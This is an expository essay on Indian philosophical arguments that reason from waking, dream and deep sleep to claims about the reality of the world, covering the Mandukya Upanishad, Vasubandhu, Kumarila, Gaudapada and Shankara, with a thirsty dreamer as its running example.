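# Waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep as an argument about the reality of the world

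## The three states and the three questions asked about them

Waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep make up all of ordinary experience. Philosophers in India have drawn conclusions about the world from these three states for more than two thousand years, and European philosophers have long used dreams in a similar way. Some have argued that what a person sees while awake is no more real than what a dreamer sees. Others have argued that one awareness is present in all three states and outlasts whatever appears in them, or that there would be no world without a mind. Each argument has had determined critics, many from the same traditions.

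A woman goes to bed thirsty, with a full glass of water beside her. She dreams that she drinks cold water from a well and that her thirst goes away. Then she sleeps for an hour or two without dreaming. When she wakes, she is still thirsty and the glass is still full.

She could infer something from each change of state. When the dream began, she noticed nothing odd and believed the well was real, so she may conclude that she can be completely wrong about where she is, and wonder whether she is wrong now. She may also conclude that her mind can produce the look and taste of water when there is none to drink. When the dream gave way to dreamless sleep, the well vanished and nothing took its place. Perhaps a world exists only while someone experiences it, or perhaps she had just stopped noticing things. On waking, she sees that the glass is where she left it and the clock has moved on two hours,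 and infers that the room continued to exist while she slept.

She might also say that she slept well and knew nothing. Raju (2013) explains in *Consciousness in Gaudapada's Mandukya-karika* that Shankara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, treated this remark as a memory. Shankara reasoned that to remember the sleep, she must somehow have been aware during it. He belonged to the Advaita Vedanta school, which holds that only one undivided consciousness, Brahman, is ultimately real.

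### The Mandukya Upanishad

Advaita philosophers most often start from the Mandukya Upanishad, a text of twelve short prose verses. The Upanishads are the closing portions of the Veda, the oldest Hindu scripture. Nobody knows who composed the Mandukya. King (1995), in *Early Advaita Vedanta and Buddhism*, places it in the first two centuries of the Common Era. Olivelle (1998), in *The Early Upanisads*, judges that it "cannot be much older than the beginning of the common era", but warns that any dating of the Upanishads more precise than a few centuries is unreliable.

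Two Upanishads, the Brihadaranyaka and the Chandogya, had compared the states long before. Olivelle dates both to the seventh or sixth century BCE, give or take a century. In the Brihadaranyaka, the sage Yajnavalkya tells King Janaka that a waking person sees by both the sun and the inner light of the self, while a dreamer has only the inner light. A person moves between waking and dream like a fish swimming between two banks, and at last comes to rest in a sleep without desire or fear. As King observes, this more or less reverses common sense, since in this account dreams give a better view of the self than waking does, and deep sleep a better one than dreams. In the Chandogya, the god Indra objects that deep sleep is the annihilation of consciousness, not bliss, and his teacher Prajapati replies that the true self lies beyond all three states.

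The Mandukya adds a compact scheme. Its second verse identifies the self with Brahman and divides the self into four quarters, which verses 3 to 7 describe in order.

Verse 3 describes waking, which Ross translates in *The Mandukya Upanishad* as the "outwardly cognitive" quarter. The waking self is aware of things outside it and enjoys "gross" (material) objects. It has seven limbs and nineteen mouths. Ross explains the mouths as five senses, five organs of action (including speech and the hands), five vital principles and four faculties of mind. In verse 4, the dreaming self has the same seven limbs and nineteen mouths, but its awareness is directed inward and its objects are finer.

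Verse 5 describes deep sleep. The sleeper desires nothing and sees no dream; awareness has become a single mass and consists of bliss. Verse 6 is a hymn to a lord and inner controller from whom all beings come and to whom they return. Ross notes that readers of different schools disagree about whether this lord is the self in deep sleep or belongs with the next verse.

Verse 7 describes "the fourth" almost entirely by saying what it is not. It is not aware of what is inside, what is outside, or both. It is not the massed awareness of deep sleep, but it is not unconscious either. No one can see it, grasp it or put it into words. The verse has only a few positive phrases, among them that the fourth is peaceful and nondual (without any division into two) and that the world of appearances ends in it. The verse concludes, "He is the Self. He is to be known."

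Advaita commentators resist calling the fourth a state, although the name suggests one more in a series and King does write of a fourth state. Nikhilananda (1949), in *Mandukya Upanishad (Gaudapa Karika and Shankara Bhashya)*, insists that the word "state" is never used for the fourth in the Upanishad or in the writings of its commentators Gaudapada and Shankara. Raju's reason is that waking, dream and deep sleep come and go, and each excludes the others, whereas the fourth stays the same beneath them. The stock comparison is with a rope that someone in bad light takes for a snake, then a garland, then a streak of water, where the rope is not a fourth item alongside those three.

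These verses are scripture. On the mainstream Hindu view, as Olivelle describes it, the Veda has no author, human or divine; ancient seers "heard" it. A believer therefore has a reason to accept verse 7 that does not depend on argument. The verses themselves contain very little argument; they give an ordered description, which the commentators turned into reasoning. Gaudapada, who probably lived in the sixth century, wrote 215 verses on the Mandukya in four chapters. By Nikhilananda's account, the first chapter rests on scripture and the other three try to reach the same result by reason alone. Shankara, by contrast, accepted nonduality on the authority of the Upanishads and thought that independent reasoning could not prove it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara*.

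Shankara also assumed that the three states cover all human experience. If they do, anything that holds in waking, dreams and dreamless sleep holds in every experience anyone can have.

### Three questions

The thirsty sleeper's night raises three separate questions, and arguments from the states often slide from one to another.

- Can a person tell from inside which state she is in? At the well, could she find out that she is dreaming? Looking at the glass, can she find out that she is awake?
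- Are the contents of one state more real than those of another? Is the water in the glass more real than the water in the well?
- Does a world need a mind? Would there be water in the glass if nobody ever perceived it or thought of it?

If she cannot tell at the well that she is dreaming, the dreamed water may still be less real than the water in the glass, because her failure to notice a difference doesn't show that there is none. If she has a lucid dream, she knows that she is dreaming, but she still has to work out what that means for the water. Which state ranks highest is also an open question. Common sense puts waking at the top, but *Sleep as a State of Consciousness in Advaita Vedanta* explains that Advaitins take sleep to reveal how things are and waking to be "at bottom delusive".

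Even if the glass ranks as more real than the well, say because other people can drink from it and it is still there in the morning, that would not show that it exists apart from minds. An idealist, who holds that the world is mental or depends on mind, can accept the ranking and add that the glass is just a steadier and more public appearance. Existing apart from individual minds would not show that the glass is fully real either. Shankara held that external objects do not depend on individual minds, because different people perceive them alike, but that they are still less than fully real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a third position between the real and the wholly unreal.

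Being able to tell the states apart also does not settle whether the glass needs a mind to exist. Someone who could never be sure of being awake might still be lying beside a glass that exists independently of any mind. People who worry about dreaming in this way usually assume that there is a mind-independent world to be wrong about. Someone who always knew when they were awake could still live in a world made only of experiences.

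### Three meanings of "real"

The question about ranking has a further complication, which is that "more real" can mean at least three things.

**Sublation** occurs when a later cognition cancels an earlier one by showing that it was false. The teaching site Advaita Vision uses the example of a traveller who learns that the water ahead is a mirage. The traveller stops believing in the water, even if the shimmer stays. Something is real in this sense if no later cognition cancels it, and for Advaitins it is fully real if nothing cancels it in the past, present or future.

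**Mind-independence** is existence that does not depend on anyone's perceiving or thinking. A glass that is real in this sense would still be on the table if every mind disappeared. This is the sense of "real" used in realism, the view that the world exists whether or not anyone experiences it.

**Permanence** is freedom from change. Shankara defines the real as what does not change its nature. His example is clay, which a potter can turn from a lump into a pot or a plate. The clay remains through each change of shape, so by this definition it is more real than the pot.

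Advaita writers tend to treat sublation and permanence as one idea. *Classical Advaitic Definitions of 'Substance' and the Unreality of the World* presents "not subject to any transformations" and "not sublated" as two wordings of a single definition. In everyday use they differ, because a thing can change without being sublated. When a green leaf turns yellow in autumn, the later sight of it does not show the earlier one to be false.

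If "real" means permanent, then the everyday world is unreal because it changes, and this follows without any appeal to dreams. But "unreal" here does not mean nonexistent. As *Classical Advaitic Definitions of 'Substance' and the Unreality of the World* points out, Advaitins distinguish an everyday object such as a pot from the horn of a hare, their standard example of something that does not exist at all.

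### The form of an Indian inference

Classical Indian philosophers debated in public and gave their arguments a set form. The shortest version has a thesis, a reason and an example: there is fire on the hill, because there is smoke, as in a kitchen. Gillon (1998), in *Inference, Indian theories of*, uses letters to set out the logic. The thesis is that a subject *p* has a property *S*, and the reason is that *p* has another property *H*. The two are connected by a general rule, called pervasion, that whatever has *H* has *S*. The example is a familiar thing, *d*, that everyone agrees has both properties.

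For debate there was a longer version with five parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) gives this specimen from a fifth-century commentary on the rules of reasoning:

| Part | Sanskrit name | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | *pratijna* | Sound is not eternal |
| Reason | *hetu* | because it arises. |
| Example | *drshtanta* | A pot arises, and is not eternal. |
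| Application | *upanaya* | Sound likewise arises. |
| Conclusion | *nigamana* | Therefore sound is not eternal. |

A good inference of this kind must meet several conditions. The subject must have the property given as the reason, so sound must in fact arise. Something else must have both that property and the one being proved, like the pot, which arises and is not eternal. Anything that lacks the property being proved must also lack the one given as the reason, so nothing eternal can arise. The example must be something other than the subject, or the argument is circular.

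An opponent can attack at any of these points. In arguments from dreams, waking objects are usually the subject and dreamed objects the example, so most of the dispute is over what *H*, the property the glass and the well share, is supposed to be, and whether everything that has it is unreal.

### Who argues what

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes raised the best-known doubt about whether we can tell the states apart. Some of his modern critics draw on laboratory studies of sleepers to answer him.

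The Indian schools of Vedanta, which all claim to interpret the Upanishads, disagree on how to rank waking and dreaming. Gaudapada argues from the unreality of dreamed things to the unreality of waking ones, and Shankara defends the argument in one place and limits the comparison in another. Two later Vedantins, Ramanuja and Madhva, deny that dreams are unreal. Radpour (2015), in *A Brief Survey of Vedāntic Oneirology*, reports that for Ramanuja God creates the things a person dreams of, as reward or punishment for minor deeds. For Madhva, God makes dreams out of impressions stored in the mind. On this view the dream is real, and the dreamer's only error is to take its contents for things of the waking world.

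The case against a world outside the mind begins with Vasubandhu, a Buddhist of about the fifth century. He wrote for Yogacara, the school usually read as holding that what we experience is mind only. Kumarila, from a Hindu school devoted to interpreting Vedic ritual, wrote a detailed refutation of the argument from dreams. Dharmakirti, a later Buddhist, and George Berkeley, an Irish bishop of the eighteenth century, reached idealist conclusions through arguments that hardly depend on dreams.

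Philosophers also debated Indra's complaint about deep sleep long afterwards. Advaitins answer it with the "witness", an awareness that they say is present unchanged in all three states. The realist logicians of the Nyaya school deny that this witness exists.

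## Vasubandhu's use of dreams against external objects, and Kumarila's refutation

In the *Twenty Verses* and his own prose commentary on them, Vasubandhu defends the claim that everything ordinary beings experience is only cognition. Silk (2016), in *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)*, translates the claim as "Manifestation-Only". Vasubandhu explains that he uses "manifestation", "cognition", "thought" and "mind" as synonyms, and that "only" rules out external objects. He cites a Buddhist scripture in support and compares ordinary experience to that of someone with an eye disease who sees hairs in the air or a second moon.

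A realist objects that waking experience has an order that cognition without objects could not have. He points to four features of this order.

- **Fixed place.** If no village causes the sight of a village, why does a traveller see it here and not everywhere?
- **Fixed time.** Why does he see it there at some times and not always?
- **Agreement.** Why does everyone present see the village, when only the person with the eye disease sees the hairs?
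- **Practical effects.** Waking food and drink relieve hunger and thirst, and waking poison and weapons do harm. Why do the dreamed ones do nothing of the kind?

The woman who dreamed of drinking at the well woke up thirsty, which is just the sort of case he has in mind.

### Dreams, ghosts and hells

Vasubandhu uses dreams alone to show that experiences can have a definite place and time without external objects. A dreamer sees a grove or a woman at a particular place and time, not everywhere or always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* describes a man who dreams of looking at shells on a Long Island beach in the summer of his eighth year. The shells have a definite place and date while he dreams, and he realises that there were no shells only when he wakes.

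To show that an experience can have practical effects without an external object, Vasubandhu cites nocturnal emission, in which a dreamer emits semen without a partner. A realist could answer that arousal in a real body caused the emission and the dreamed partner did nothing. But Vasubandhu only needs an effect that occurs without the object that seemed to produce it. He doesn't need dreamed water to quench thirst, which it doesn't.

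Dreams are less useful for explaining why different people perceive the same things, because people asleep in the same room do not normally share a dream. Vasubandhu therefore uses the example of hungry ghosts, which in Buddhist belief are beings reborn into hunger and thirst because of their past deeds. They all see a river of pus, with guards holding staffs and swords, because their past deeds are having the same effect.

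He then offers the Buddhist hells as a case with all four features. The beings in hell all see guards, dogs, crows and moving iron mountains at particular places and times, and the torture hurts. Yet Vasubandhu denies that the guards exist. If they felt the burning iron ground as the others do, they could hardly stand there torturing anyone, and if they did not feel it, they would not be the kind of being that is born in hell.

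The objector suggests that the guards are pieces of matter, which the sufferers' past deeds produce and set in motion. Vasubandhu asks why we should not suppose instead that the result occurs in the sufferers' minds, where the deeds left their traces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this puts a Buddhist realist on the defensive from the start. Buddhists commonly believed that karma, the moral force of past deeds, shapes the surroundings into which beings are born. A realist who shared that belief had to explain how deeds could affect physical things such as mountains.

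Readers who do not believe in these hells cannot accept Vasubandhu's only examples of agreement. They may still find a shared hallucination conceivable, but they have no actual case of one as stable and widely shared as the waking world.

The realist had argued that since experience is orderly, there must be external objects. A single orderly experience without objects is enough to refute that inference. But even if we accept every one of Vasubandhu's examples, they don't show that waking experience has no objects, just as a wax apple that looks real doesn't show that there are no real apples.

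### The sleeper who does not know

Vasubandhu also argues that nobody can say coherently what an external object would be. It cannot be a whole over and above its parts, or many separate atoms, because nobody perceives either. It cannot be a cluster of atoms, because an atom with neighbours on six sides would have parts and so would not be an atom. If the atom had no sides, its neighbours would all occupy the same place as it does, and the whole cluster would be the size of one atom. Nor can the object be a single undivided thing, because if the ground were like that, a walker would cross all of it in one step.

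This argument does not depend on dreams, but Vasubandhu returns to them when the objector appeals to perception. The objector asks how people come to think "this is before my eyes" if there is no object. Vasubandhu replies that they think this in dreams too. He adds that by the time anyone has the thought, the visual cognition it refers to is over. The objector says that people can remember only what they have experienced, so there must have been an object to experience. Vasubandhu answers that memory requires only an earlier cognition in which an object appeared.

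The objector then argues that people know for themselves that dreamed things do not exist. If waking things were equally unreal, people would know that too, but they do not. Vasubandhu answers in verse 17 that a sleeper does not know that the things in a dream are absent until he wakes up. In his view, long habits of error keep ordinary people asleep in the same way. They will recognise that waking objects are absent only when they gain a liberating insight beyond ordinary thought.

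This answer explains why nobody would notice if external objects did not exist. But people would also notice nothing missing if the objects did exist, so the answer adds no evidence against them. It also commits Vasubandhu to a second awakening, in which people wake from ordinary waking life as they now wake from a dream.

Vasubandhu accepts that dreaming and waking differ in some respects. If neither has external objects, the objector asks, why don't good and bad deeds in a dream have the same karmic results as waking ones? Vasubandhu answers that torpor overpowers the dreaming mind. The objector also asks how a butcher can kill a ram if there are no bodies. Vasubandhu replies that death is a break in one stream of cognition, which another stream can cause directly, and cites the story of a forest that sages emptied of living beings by their anger alone. He therefore denies matter but accepts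 other minds. Hillis, in *An introduction and translation of Vinitadeva's explanation of the first ten verses*, stresses that Vasubandhu accepts many separate minds, not one Absolute Mind.

### Does Vasubandhu deny the external world?

Vasubandhu's dream cases show only that there might be no external objects, so scholars disagree about where he argues that there are none, or whether he does so at all.

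Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, find the argument in the plan of the whole work. In their view Vasubandhu relies on the principle that a thing exists if some means of knowledge reveals it, and does not exist if none does. He accepts three means of knowledge and goes through them in turn:

| Verses | Means of knowledge | What Vasubandhu tries to show |
|---|---|---|
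| 1 to 7 | Inference | Nothing about experience forces anyone to infer external objects. |
| 8 to 15 | Scripture | The Buddha spoke of sense objects for the sake of his listeners and did not mean it literally. |
| 16 to 17 | Perception | The thought that one has perceived an object can arise without one. |

On this reading, the attack on atoms plays a supporting role by showing that the Buddha cannot have meant his words about sense objects literally, because no account of such objects makes sense. Once all three sources have failed, the reader is meant to conclude that there are no such objects. Kellner and Taber find the same strategy in an earlier work, where Vasubandhu argues that there is no self because neither perception nor inference reveals one.

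An argument from a lack of evidence can be reasonable, but only if the thing in question would have been detected had it existed. Kellner and Taber mention the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When careful experiments failed to detect it, physicists concluded that it did not exist. Dharmakirti, writing after Vasubandhu, rejected arguments of this kind about things we cannot perceive, since such things might exist without ever causing anyone to be aware of them.

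The realist, though, thinks he is looking at an external object. If Kellner and Taber are right about the plan of the argument, much of it therefore depends on verse 16, where Vasubandhu sets aside the evidence of perception, partly by comparing perception with dreaming.

Other scholars think that Vasubandhu draws no conclusion about what exists. Richard Hayes and Bruce Hall, whom Kellner and Taber discuss, take him to advise people to keep to what appears and posit nothing behind it. Claus Oetke points out that even if we never experience a material body, it does not follow that none exist. *External-World Skepticism in Classical India* (2017) also reads Vasubandhu as concerned with what people can know, which brings his conclusion close to scepticism about the external world.

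Hillis takes the opposite view, that Vasubandhu categorically rejects external objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him an idealist about both experience and its causes, but adds that he thought ultimate reality is beyond language, so "mind" is as mistaken a description of it as "external object".

Vasubandhu's discussion of the butcher is good evidence for the idealist reading. If he were only suspending judgement about bodies, he would not have needed to explain how a ram can die without one. Kellner and Taber also find these later replies very hard to square with the view that he is only describing experience. But on any of these readings, the dream cases themselves prove at most a possibility.

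### The inference from dreams

Later Buddhists defended a formal inference that goes much further. In the version that Kellner and Taber quote from Prajnakaragupta, waking cognition (the subject, *p*) lacks an external object (the property to be proved, *S*) because it is a cognition (the reason, *H*), as a dream is (the example, *d*).

The formal inference needs the general rule that every cognition lacks an external object, whereas each of Vasubandhu's replies to the realist needed only one example of a cognition without an object. Hisayasu Kobayashi has argued that the opening of the *Twenty Verses* is a prototype of the formal inference. Kellner and Taber disagree, partly because this reading would leave Vasubandhu open to obvious objections that he does not answer. Uddyotakara, of the Nyaya school, and Kumarila were the first Hindu philosophers to raise these objections, and Shankara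 later criticised the same inference.

### Kumarila's objections

Kumarila was active around 660, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*. He discusses the inference at length in the *Shlokavarttika*, a critical commentary in verse. As Dixit, Shah and Malvania explain in *Slokavartika a Study*, he begins by defining its terms. The subject is waking cognition of things such as pillars. A cognition is "false" here if it has no object external to itself. The_words "external to itself" matter because his Buddhist opponents hold that every cognition is aware of itself.

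If no cognition has an object, nobody can understand the thesis that waking cognition is false, because understanding it requires awareness of waking cognition and of falsity. If someone does understand the thesis, then at least one cognition has an object, namely the thesis itself.

In verses 43 to 46 of the *Shlokavarttika*, Kumarila makes the same complaint about the words. He argues that if "cognition" and "false" have no object, they have no meaning, and so there is no thesis to state. In ordinary usage, a cognition is always of something. The Buddhist cannot accept the word in that sense and his opponent will accept it only in that sense, so they have no agreed subject to debate.

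A Buddhist might exempt his own inference and say that all other cognitions are false. Kumarila replies that the awareness of those cognitions as "other" does not come from the inference, so it would have to be false as well. He also considers an opponent who uses realist premises only to persuade realists, without accepting them himself, and asks what persuaded that opponent.

**A dream is false only because waking cancels it.** People call a dreamed well false because the dreamer finds no well when she wakes. Kumarila holds that her waking cognition can cancel, or sublate, the dream only if it is itself true. If the Buddhist declares waking cognition false too, he loses his reason for calling the dream false, and can no longer use it as his example of false cognition.

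Kumarila turns this into a counter-inference, which Dixit and colleagues find in verses 79 and 80. He argues that ordinary waking cognition is true because no later cognition contradicts it, and his example is the waking cognition that contradicts a dream. The Buddhist cannot reject this example without giving up his own example of the dream.

Kumarila's refutation rests on his general view that people are entitled to trust a cognition until something shows it to be false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he argues that demanding proof first would start an infinite regress, because the proof would be another cognition and would need its own proof.

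The Buddhist may reply that something does contradict waking cognition. A dream cannot contradict it, since the dream would then have to be true. So he appeals to the yogi, someone said to have extraordinary powers of perception, who sees that there are no external objects. Vasubandhu's second awakening has the same role in verse 17.

Kumarila answers that we cannot know what a yogi sees, because rival schools all claim the support of one yogi or another. If one yogi reports that external objects exist and another that they do not, everyone else's perception supports the first. Dixit and colleagues add, from the same passage, that the yogi's perceptions also belong to waking life, so if all waking perceptions are false, his are too.

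*Refutation of Idealism*, a chapter of the same study, reports a further objection to the comparison with dreams from verses 99 and 100. Anyone can discover that a dream was false by waking up, without special powers, so the dream example does not support the idea that people with special powers could discover the same about waking.

### Whether dreams have objects after all

Kumarila also attacks the example by denying that dreams lack objects. He holds that dreamers are aware of real things they perceived earlier, in this life or a previous one, but with their places and times mixed up. He explains waking illusions in a similar way. A whirling firebrand causes the appearance of a circle of fire, and clouds of a certain shape, together with memories of houses, cause the appearance of a city in the sky. Even the idea of a hare's horn has real ingredients, because people have seen hares and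 horns on other animals.

The *Nyaya Sutra*, the founding text of the Nyaya school, had included a similar argument. At 4.2.31–32 an opponent claims that belief in the means and objects of knowledge is like belief in the objects of a dream, or in a magic show, a city in the clouds or a mirage. This claim is broader than the Buddhist inference because it also doubts the means of knowledge.

The reply at 4.2.33 is that the opponent has given only a comparison, not a reason. Vatsyayana, the earliest commentator whose work survives, considers one reason the opponent might give, which is that dreamed things do not exist because people do not find them on waking. He replies that, by the same reasoning, the things people do find on waking must exist.

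Sutra 4.2.34 compares belief in dreamed objects to memory and imagination, which Vatsyayana says draw on things a person has already perceived. On this account, the woman could dream of a well because she had seen wells, or at least things from which her mind could assemble one.

The next three sutras concern error in general. Knowledge of the truth destroys a false belief, as waking destroys belief in the dream (4.2.35). In Vatsyayana's example, someone mistakes a post for a man. When he learns better, the mistake disappears but the post remains. A false cognition is itself real, because people can observe that it occurs and what causes it (4.2.36). It involves two things, the post that is there and the man the observer takes it for (4.2.37). Someone with no idea of a man could not make that mistake.

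These arguments give realists a good explanation of dreams, but they do not refute Vasubandhu. He can agree that dreams borrow from waking experience and explain this borrowing as he explained memory. To dream of a well, the woman needs earlier cognitions in which a well appeared, but whether a real well caused those cognitions is the point in dispute.

### What a Buddhist can answer

Some of Kumarila's objections are weak. He complains, for instance, that the Buddhist's reason, "because it is a cognition", merely repeats the subject. *Refutation of Idealism* calls this "sheer confusion of thought". Waking and dream cognitions share the property of being cognitions, and the form of the inference is fine, but the rule it needs may not be true.

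A Buddhist can also answer much of the charge that the thesis removes its own object. "Object" can mean either what a cognition is about or a thing outside the mind. A person can think about a dragon, and the word "dragon" has a meaning, even though there are no dragons. Similarly, someone can understand and state the thesis without any material thing corresponding to it.

But the thesis is about other cognitions, including other people's, and these lie outside the cognition of the person thinking about them. This causes no difficulty if "external" means only "material", but Vasubandhu sets a stricter standard. In his commentary on verse 10, he says that if one cognition had another as its external object, he could not prove that there is only cognition. In verse 21, he says that ordinary people's knowledge of other minds, and even of their own, does not show those minds as they really are.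 Kumarila's objection still has force here, because it is hard to see how an ordinary person could then know that *all* cognitions lack objects.

The best reply to the argument from cancellation is to explain cancellation without external objects. The dreamed well fits badly with what comes before and after it, since the woman is still thirsty and nobody else remembers a well. The glass fits the rest of her experience and what other people report. On this view, waking corrects the dream because waking cognitions belong to a larger and steadier pattern. Some of what Vasubandhu says supports this account, since he holds that minds influence one another and that torpor affects the dreaming mind. A Buddhist can then accept that waking cognition is "true" in a practical sense and still deny that it has external objects.

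This reply successfully defends the doctrine, but not the inference from dreams. If a dream is false because it fits badly with the rest of experience, most waking cognitions are not false in that way, so the example proves nothing about them. If a dream is false because it has no external object, the Buddhist still has to explain why waking cognition must also be false just because it is cognition. The usual evidence that there was no well is that the woman woke up in a room without one. A Buddhist who uses this evidence relies on waking cognition to show what is there, but his conclusion denies that it can.

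Kumarila's counter-inference has a weakness of its own, because the woman at the well could have used it in her dream. Nothing had yet contradicted her perception of the water, so by his reasoning the water was real. Vasubandhu's remark that sleepers do not know the truth until they wake is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of contradiction so far as proof. Kumarila can reply, from his general view of knowledge, that she was entitled to believe in the water until she woke, although she was wrong. People who are awake would then be entitled to believe in external objects until something contradicts them. That is a good reason to go on believing in the glass, but it does not guarantee that nothing will ever contradict that belief.

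A Buddhist who wants to take away that entitlement needs something that contradicts waking experience, and a yogi's report can do this only for people who already trust the yogi. Vasubandhu partly concedes the point in his last verse, where he says that the full doctrine is beyond reasoning and known only to Buddhas. For everyone else he still has the argument about atoms, and later Buddhists argued that a colour and the awareness of it are never found apart, but neither argument depends on dreams.

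## Gaudapada's inference from dreams to the waking world, and Shankara's two uses of it

Gaudapada also argues from dreams to the unreality of waking things, but he holds that one thing is fully real, the single unchanging Self that perceives both the dreamed well and the glass beside the bed. He makes this argument in the first fifteen verses of the second chapter of the *Karika*, his verses on the Mandukya Upanishad. They are terse, and people usually read them with a prose commentary that tradition credits to Shankara. Not everyone is sure he wrote it, so "the commentator" is the safer name for its author.

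The commentator promises to prove by reasoning alone that duality is unreal. According to a gloss in Wisdom Library's *Kārikā, verse 2.1*, the proof is for Buddhists, Jains and others who do not accept the authority of the Veda.

### No room and no time

Gaudapada starts with the things people see in dreams. Verse 1 gives two reasons why they are unreal: they are inside the body, and the space there is too small for them. A dreamer may see a mountain or an elephant, but neither could fit there. The commentator needs both reasons because a jar under a cloth is also inside something but is real.

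Verse 2 rules out the possibility that the dreamer leaves the body and visits the mountain. As the commentary in Nikhilananda explains, a man who has only just fallen asleep may find himself hundreds of yojanas away (a yojana is eight or nine miles), in a place that takes a month to reach, so he has no time for the journey. If he had made it, he would wake up there and not in his bed, and the people he met would say afterwards that they had seen him.

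Verse 3 adds support from scripture. The Brihadaranyaka Upanishad says that there are no chariots in the dream state, and the commentator takes this to repeat what reasoning has already shown.

These are good reasons to think that the thirsty woman never went to a well, but they all rely on what is known from waking life, such as the size of a body, the length of a road and the word of people who were awake. A gloss printed with Nikhilananda's translation concedes that the unreality of dreams "can be known from the waking condition alone", and says the argument is meant for people who believe in space and time. Gaudapada goes on to conclude that bodies and roads are unreal too, so he is open to the objection Kumarila made against the Buddhists, that waking can cancel a dream only if waking is true.

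Advaitins have a partial answer. Shankara's disciple Sureshvara compared the knowledge that destroys ignorance to a medicine that disappears once it has cured the disease, as Barua reports in *Classical Advaitic Definitions of 'Substance' and the Unreality of the World*. An argument might work the same way, so that the person it has convinced could then give up its premises. This explains how someone could stop needing the argument, but it gives an opponent no reason to accept the argument in the first place.

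### The inference at verse 4

In verse 4 Gaudapada extends his claim to waking things. In Panoli's translation, in *Mandukya*, he says that they are unreal just as dreamed things are, and that dreamed things differ in being confined within the body. He doesn't say what the two have in common that makes both unreal. The commentator supplies this in a full five-part inference. The commentator argues that waking objects are illusory because people perceive them, like the objects in a dream. People perceive dreamed objects, which are illusory, and they perceive waking objects too, so waking objects are also illusory. In verse 5 Gaudapada says that the wise treat the two states as one, on a "well-known ground" that he again leaves for the commentator to explain.

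If this is right, the glass is as unreal as the well. Advaita Vision's *Waking World is also Unreal* sums up the reason as "because we experience it" but acknowledges that this "does not sound very convincing".

The inference needs a general rule that whatever anyone perceives is unreal. But dreamed things may be both perceived and unreal without being unreal *because* someone perceives them. Gaudapada himself called the dreamed elephant unreal because there was no room for it and no time to go and find it. That reason does not apply to an elephant in the street, which has plenty of room, and the commentator grants that waking objects differ from dreamed ones in this respect.

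Nyaya logicians called such a hidden factor an *upadhi*, or "additional condition". In their standard example, someone sees that fire often comes with smoke and infers that there is smoke wherever there is fire. But fire smokes only when the fuel is damp, and red-hot iron gives off no smoke. Similarly, perceived things might be unreal only when they also have some other defect.

The rule is hard to refute outright. A critic would have to point to something both perceived and real, but anything he points to will be a waking object, whose reality is in dispute. The Advaitin believes in a Self that is real and that nobody perceives as an object, so for him the rule has no exceptions. For an opponent who doesn't already believe in such a Self, the only evidence for the rule is dreams and illusions, which he has other reasons for thinking unreal. Since the commentator is offering a proof, the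 stalemate counts against him.

To explain why seeing a thing should make it unreal, he might argue that the thing depends on a seer, and that whatever depends on something else is not fully real. But while the woman's seeing the glass depends on her, the glass itself may not. Anyone who thinks the glass also depends on her needs a separate argument, and dreams don't provide one.

### Must the real be permanent?

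Gaudapada gives another reason in verse 6. He says that what does not exist at the beginning or the end does not exist in the middle either. The commentator's example is a mirage, and he thinks everyone agrees about it. The water in a glass was not there before someone poured it and will not be there after someone drinks it, so by this principle it is not really there now.

This looks plainly false as a claim about ordinary existence. If a match burns for ten seconds, a flame exists for those ten seconds. The mirage doesn't support the claim, because a mirage that lasted for ever would still hold no water. Travellers learn that there is no water by walking to the place and finding sand, not by noticing that the mirage came and went.

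So Gaudapada must mean something stricter by "exist". Barua sets out his reasoning as a definition and three premises:

- **Definition:** "Reality" means whatever cannot be modified.
- **Premise 1:** Anything that changes is not Reality.
- **Premise 2:** The world of experience changes.
- **First conclusion:** So the world of experience is not Reality.
- **Premise 3:** Anything other than Reality lacks substantival existence.
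- **Second conclusion:** So the world of experience lacks substantival existence.

Premise 1 follows from the definition and nobody denies premise 2, so the first conclusion holds. But it adds only a special use of the word "Reality" to the claim that the world changes. Any stronger conclusion depends on premise 3, which Barua traces to verse 6. Substantival existence is roughly existence as a thing with a nature of its own. Premise 3 needs an argument unless lacking such a nature just means being changeable, in which case the second conclusion only repeats that the world changes.

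Gaudapada does argue for it later in the *Karika*. He says that a thing's nature is what it never loses, as fire never loses its heat, so nothing real can turn into something else. He also argues that nothing real can come into being. The commentator puts this as a dilemma: if a thing already exists, it can't be born, and if it doesn't exist, there is nothing to be born. So births and endings must be appearances.

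The example of a potter could answer the dilemma. Before he starts there is no pot, but there is clay, and he gives it a new shape, so nothing non-existent has to do anything. An Advaitin will reply that only the clay was ever real, and that "pot" is a name for one of its shapes. But the clay really does have that shape while it holds water, and it did not have it before. Clay also changes, so the Advaitin must keep looking for something beneath it that never does.

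The definition doesn't guarantee that he will find it. Nagarjuna, a Buddhist philosopher of about 200 CE, also held that anything with a nature of its own could not change, so he and Gaudapada agree on premise 1, as Barua points out. But Nagarjuna began from the Buddhist teaching that everything arises in dependence on other things, and concluded that nothing has a nature of its own. Gaudapada began from an unchanging Brahman, and concluded that there is one such nature and that all change is apparent.

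Advaitins want the real to be permanent partly because a permanent thing could never turn out to be false, though a thing can change without having been false, as the yellowing leaf did. Another motive is independence. Barua sets out a parallel argument from Shankara in which Reality is what depends on no cause, so the world is not Reality because it depends on Brahman. Shankara says that a gold bracelet is unreal because it has no existence beyond the gold. Ramanuja's school replied that a thing can depend on something else and still be truly real. Shankara's premise that the world depends on Brahman comes from the Upanishads, so an opponent who rejects their authority need not accept it.

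Advaitins still kept the definition. Dasgupta (1932), in *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2*, explains that Vedanta calls its ultimate reality real in the sense that it never changes. Vaidya (2026), comparing Shankara with the contemporary philosopher David Chalmers, uses permanence in time as one test of what is real.

### Gaudapada's replies to objections

In verse 7 Gaudapada considers the objection that waking things are useful and dreamed things are not. Waking water relieves thirst, for example, but dreamed water does not. Vasubandhu's realist opponent had raised the same objection, and Vasubandhu answered with an example of a dream that has a bodily effect. Gaudapada instead claims that waking things are also useless in dreams.

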